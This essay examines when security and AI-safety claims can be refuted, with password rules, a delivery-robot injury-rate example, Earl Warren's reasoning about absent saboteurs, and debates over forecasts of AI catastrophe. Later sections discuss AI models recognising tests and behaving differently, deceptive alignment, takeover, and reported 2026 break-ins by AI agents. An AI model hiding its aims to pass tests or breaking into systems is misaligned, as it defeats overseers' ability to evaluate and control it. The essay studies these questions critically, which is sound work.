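1. Call a system secure if nobody will ever break into it. A successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that a system is secure, because the attack may be still to come.
2. Someone who calls a precaution necessary is claiming that every system without it is insecure. To refute this, you would need a secure system that lacks the precaution.
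3. Nobody can ever identify a secure system, so nobody can refute the claim.
4. Someone who calls a precaution sufficient takes a real risk, because one successful attack on a protected system refutes the claim.

Suppose a bank says a password must have at least eight characters, including a digit and a symbol. Herley used a password of six lowercase characters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That doesn't refute a rule like the bank's, because someone could still guess the password.

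A newly discovered attack can therefore add a precaution to the list, but no observation can remove one. Using a different password for every account is sensible advice for any one account, but Herley reports that someone with 100 accounts and a strong random password for each would have to memorise the equivalent of the first 1,362 places of pi. People can't follow all the rules and have no good way to choose between them. In a survey, 231 security experts differed greatly on how important each piece of advice was.

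The weaker claim that a precaution "improves security" has the same problem. If people who take the precaution fare no better than people who don't, its supporters can offer several explanations. The precaution may help only in circumstances that haven't occurred, as lifeboats help only when a ship sinks. Attackers may have found an easier route for now. The comparison may also have been too small. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, a comparison would probably need millions of users over several years to show a difference. Any of these explanations may be correct, but accepting one whenever a comparison finds no difference makes the claim irrefutable. Herley proposes stating beforehand the conditions in which the precaution should make a visible difference, such as a sinking ship in the case of lifeboats.

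Herley's argument is about strict refutation. A clean record still shifts the probabilities, though fifteen years with one account shifts them very little. By the exact version of the rule of three, the 95 percent upper bound on the chance that somebody guesses the password is still 18 percent a year.

### Two replies from security research

Herley and van Oorschot argue that security claims can be tested even though attackers adapt, since biologists test claims about disease-causing microbes, which also change. They are answering the usual objection that adaptive attackers make security a special case, unlike bridge building, where storms do not adapt.

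Evidence has counted against some password rules. The advice to include digits and symbols goes back to the late 1970s and rested on the assumption that it would push people towards random-looking passwords. That prediction was testable, but hardly anyone tested it for three decades, partly because websites stored passwords in a scrambled form that made them hard to study. When researchers did test it, they found that the rule did not have the predicted effect. Another study found that when organisations made people change their passwords regularly, many of the new passwords were easy to guess from the old ones.

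These studies don't contradict Herley's logic, because a determined supporter could still say that the rules stop some other attack. But they make the conclusion less bleak, because people usually have a reason for recommending a precaution, and evidence can refute that reason even when it can't refute the claim that the precaution is necessary. A reviewer who can't test whether a precaution is necessary should ask how it is meant to work and test that.

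Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, accepts that no security claim is final and proposes improving claims through counterexamples. Researchers look for a flaw that the existing defences missed, repair both the system and the method that overlooked the flaw, then repeat the process. One of Böhme's examples is seL4, the core of an operating system. It has 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of mathematical proof that it keeps information confidential. Some years after the proof, researchers discovered the Spectre attack, which lets attackers work out secrets from tiny differences in how long a program takes to run. The proof had not covered timing, so a full guarantee of confidentiality now has to cover timing as well.

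This is a good way to improve claims that a defence is sufficient, but precautions still accumulate, because each counterexample adds a requirement and none can show that an old one is pointless.

### Why a rate can be refuted

Herley's proof has an exception that is important for safety claims. A prediction that something will happen is impossible to refute "unless an interval is specified". Suppose the bank claims that criminals guess at least one in every 1,000 short passwords each year. If 3,000 customers use short passwords for a year and criminals guess none of them, the claim is probably false, because the chance of that result would be at most 5 percent if the claim were true. The bank could then drop its rule, provided it would have noticed a guessed password. It would need to check again later, since criminals might change their methods.

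People who say "the fleet is safe" mean that its robots are safe enough, not that they will never hurt anyone. No number of injuries can refute that claim until someone specifies a limit. Evidence could refute the claim that "the fleet injures at most 3 people per million hours". A fleet with exactly that rate would have only a 3.4 percent chance of injuring seven or more people in a million hours, so seven injuries would be a good reason to abandon the claim. Stating the limit doesn't settle whether 3 is acceptable, but it lets people debate that directly.

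### How people protect a safety claim from evidence

Even a claim with a number can't be refuted if the company can decide afterwards which injuries count. Suppose the company claims that its robots injure at most three people per million hours, but they injure nine in a million hours, six of them on ice. The company then says that its claim covered only dry pavements, which leaves three injuries and appears to meet the limit. But if 200,000 of the hours were icy, the company has to remove those too. Three injuries in the other 800,000 hours is an observed rate of 3.75 per million, which is still above the limit.

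Philosophers call this move "no true Scotsman", after someone who claims that no Scotsman puts sugar in his porridge and, when shown one who does, replies that he isn't a *true* Scotsman. The robot company's narrower claim may be correct, and limiting the robots to dry pavements may be wise. But the company chose that claim to fit these nine injuries, so it needs new data to test the claim.

Companies can also reclassify an incident as misuse. Sometimes they are right, as when a man breaks his toe kicking a robot. But a woman who trips over a robot while looking at her phone is using the pavement normally, so a safety claim about pavements has to cover her. The excuse is weakest when an AI developer claims that its safeguards prevent misuse, because any misuse that gets past the safeguards contradicts that claim.

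A third way to protect a safety claim from refutation is to credit the safeguards for a good year and blame something else for a bad one. For example, a company might say that a year without injuries shows how well its robots' collision sensors work, then blame the next year's injuries on the weather. If the good year was evidence for the sensors, the bad year has to be evidence against them. A fair test would compare similar robots with and without the sensors.

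Explaining an injury away has the same effect on the evidence as failing to record it. If the company would explain away half of all injuries, its capture probability is halved, and the likelihood ratio from a million clean hours falls from 90 to about 9.5, as calculated earlier. If it would explain away every injury, the claim would survive whether it was true or false, so its survival would not be evidence for it.

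### Earl Warren and the missing saboteurs

Claims of danger can have the same fault. On 21 February 1942, eleven weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, California's attorney general, Earl Warren, testified at a congressional hearing in San Francisco. When a questioner pointed out that Japanese Americans had committed no sabotage, Warren replied that this was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it suggested that they were waiting for the right moment. The government later interned Japanese Americans.

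*Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, an essay in the Sequences, explains the mistake in Warren's testimony, which it takes from a book by the psychologist Robyn Dawes. A secret group of saboteurs might well delay, but a lack of sabotage is still more probable if there are no saboteurs, so each quiet week should have made Warren less worried. Suppose there was a 10 percent chance that such a group existed, and a 60 percent chance that, if it did, it would stay quiet for eleven weeks. Eleven quiet weeks would then reduce the 10 percent to about 6 percent.

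Warren told the hearing that the lack of sabotage convinced him more than perhaps any other factor. His argument may have seemed convincing because quiet makes a disciplined group more likely relative to a disorganised one. Suppose the 10 percent chance that a group exists is split equally between a disorganised group, with a 10 percent chance of staying quiet for eleven weeks, and a disciplined one that was certain to. After eleven quiet weeks, the chance that either group exists falls from 10 to 5.8 percent, while the chance that the disciplined one exists rises from 5 to 5.2 percent. That tiny rise is the most that can be said for Warren's argument.

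Warren also gave no date by which the sabotage would have to happen. Sabotage would have proved him right, and he took its absence as a sign that he was right, so Japanese Americans could do nothing to clear themselves.

A sound argument close to Warren's is that capable adversaries hide, so not seeing them is only weak evidence that they are absent, and the likelihood ratio moves closer to 1. Warren went further and treated not seeing the group as evidence *for* its existence.

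AI models sometimes recognise tests and behave differently in them. But if harmless models pass a test at least as often as deceptive ones, a pass can't be evidence of deception, though it may be very weak evidence of safety. It is therefore usually too strong to say, as Navaie (2026) does in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, that "an apparent pass may itself be evidence of deceptive alignment", meaning that the model behaves well only to conceal its real aims.

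An exception is possible if harmless models are clumsy. Suppose they pass a test 80 percent of the time, while deceptive models, which are more careful, pass 99 percent of the time. A pass then favours deception by about 1.2 to 1. But a failure favours harmlessness by 20 to 1, so anyone who uses this argument has to accept a failure as evidence against deception. A person who would become more suspicious after either result is reasoning as Warren did.

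### Whether forecasts of AI catastrophe are unfalsifiable

People on both sides of the debate about AI risk accuse each other of making claims that nothing could refute. *Why They Disagree* (2025) describes the investor Marc Andreessen's argument that warnings that AI will destroy humanity are speculation, not science, because they make no testable predictions.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the case more carefully in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, their response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superhuman AI trained by anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence from a hostile superintelligence, so they ask for predictions about the weaker systems that come first. Without these, nobody could test the theory until it was too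 late. They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to predict how easily developers could make language models friendly, and then said that their theory had always allowed for it. They argue that the same reasoning would let you suspect a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone.

S.K.'s most important reply in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* is that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so even a hostile one would gain nothing by trying. A hostile model would therefore be nearly as likely to behave well as a friendly one. This is the sound argument about hidden adversaries, and it makes the good behaviour of today's models weak evidence. But the claim that future models will be hostile still needs separate evidence.

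Barnett and colleagues are also not quite consistent. They call the theory unfalsifiable, but they say it would most naturally predict that AIs plot to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch AIs doing this. If that is evidence against the theory, then the theory is falsifiable, and their real complaint is that its supporters won't accept the result.

Defenders of the forecasts can add that the optimists' theory is just as untested. If both sides expect the same behaviour until AI systems are powerful enough to take over, no observation before then can favour either side. Neither side should then be very confident without other evidence, though an untestable forecast can still be true.

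Pessimists and optimists about AI should say beforehand how many safety incidents they expect. Otherwise, both can claim that events support them. For example, a pessimist can call the 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's agents at Medicare and Hugging Face early signs of catastrophe, while an optimist can call them the sort of fault that developers find and fix.

### Whether developers' safety claims are any better

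AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* makes the corresponding criticism of developers, based on models from 2025. OpenAI reported that its model o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, yet concluded that the model could not meaningfully help novices with biological weapons. It did not explain why, or what result would have changed its conclusion. Google DeepMind did not state its thresholds for dangerous hacking ability. Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had scored too well on one biology test for that test to still rule out danger. In its report on the next generation of models, Anthropic omitted this warning and simply said that they were below the threshold.

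If a model can beat the experts and still count as harmless, readers can't tell what score would count as dangerous. AI Lab Watch acknowledges that the companies may have good unpublished reasons. It asks only that they explain how they interpret the results and what would change their minds, which it says "should be easy".

Developers can partly answer this by pointing out that their claims did change. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI moved within a few months from saying that their models lacked dangerous biological capabilities to saying that their most powerful ones might have them. They now rely on safeguards to prevent misuse. So evidence did eventually affect the original claim, though outsiders couldn't have predicted which result would do it. The new claim, in Herley's terms, is that the safeguards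 are sufficient. It is easier to refute, because one person getting past the safeguards and obtaining serious help would show that they aren't.

Some developers have also published numerical limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that will deploy a system only if it answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Evidence could refute this claim, which is an improvement, but the limit may not be strict enough, because someone who asked 20 such questions might get one answer. The same developer's limit for dishonesty on another test is one in two, so a model that lied 49 percent of the time would pass. The developer's framework also says it "may" shut a system down "if we determine" that the system makes a catastrophe materially more likely, so nobody could show that the developer had broken this promise.

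### Committing to the conditions in advance

The scientist John Platt suggested that researchers should always be ready to answer "what experiment would disprove your hypothesis?" Encouragement alone doesn't work well. Herley and van Oorschot describe a security workshop whose organisers spent three years trying to make authors state their hypotheses explicitly. They had almost no success, because enforcing the rule would have left them without any papers. A regulator or customer who can refuse approval is in a stronger position to insist on a testable claim.

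A safety claim should state which observations would make its owner withdraw it, who will look for them, and when. The person looking should be independent, because the owner has a reason to find excuses. Navaie proposes eight principles for AI safety research, which include registering hypotheses and analysis plans in advance and commissioning at least one hostile attempt to reproduce any major safety claim. In a pilot study of ten papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations but none cited an independent replication, audit or outside red-team test of its main claim. Because the sample is small, the true share with such a check could be as high as 28 percent, and only Navaie classified the papers.

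Outsiders also need access to the evidence. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the hardest to reproduce. Claude Mythos Preview came with a public technical report, a risk assessment and evaluations by two outside institutes, yet Anthropic blacked out key sections of the risk report. They want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to make authors list every safety claim in a paper, along with its scope and the material needed to check it. Under their proposal, authors who can't show that material even in confidence could mention the claim but not use it to justify releasing a model.

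The delivery company could replace "the fleet is safe" with this:

> Over the next 2 million operating hours, at all 100 depots and in all weather, our robots will injure at most 3 people per million hours. We count any injury that needs medical treatment and that a robot causes directly or indirectly, even if the person was careless, but not if the person was attacking the robot. Outside auditors will use our depots' reports, camera footage and insurance claims to count injuries, visit any depot that files no report, and publish the total three months after the last operating hour. If they count seven or more, we will withdraw this claim and take the robots off the streets.

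The three months allow for late reports. Suppose the auditors have tested their search by planting fake injury records, and established that they find half of the real injuries. If the true rate is exactly 3 injuries per million hours, they should count about three. The table gives the chance of each result for three possible fleets.

| Injuries counted | Consequence | Chance at 0.5 per million hours | Chance at 3 per million hours | Chance at 10 per million hours |
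|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The record supports the claim | 61% | 5% | Under 0.01% |
| 1 to 6 | The result is inconclusive | 39% | 92% | 13% |
| 7 or more | The company withdraws the claim | Under 0.01% | 3% | 87% |

The middle row matters because a claim that hasn't been refuted may still lack support. With four injuries, the auditors couldn't say the company was wrong, but the company couldn't put the claim in its safety case either, because it has the burden of proof. It would need more hours, and should fix the number beforehand, since a company that can stop whenever the total looks good has an unfair advantage. A longer trial also gives a good fleet a better chance of passing. With 4 million hours, the company could allow one counted injury. A fleet with a rate of 0.5 would then succeed 74 percent of the time instead of 61, and a fleet with a rate of 3 would succeed less than 2 percent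 of the time.

The list of conditions for withdrawing the claim can't be complete. If the auditors discovered that managers had been deleting camera footage, the company should withdraw the claim even though its list didn't mention deleted footage. When a listed condition is met, the company can't argue for keeping the claim, and reviewers can still act on findings that nobody anticipated.

Waiting for seven injuries is also a bad way to test a claim about catastrophes, so the conditions that would refute such a claim have to involve warning signs that appear earlier and do less damage. An AI developer could promise to withdraw a model if, within a month, an outside team that knows how the safeguards work can get past them on any request from an agreed list. Someone who forecasts catastrophe could name a kind of behaviour that weaker models should show by a certain year, in tests where they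 have a real opportunity to show it and no obvious reason to hide it. A forecaster who can't name one should admit that the forecast rests on theory alone.
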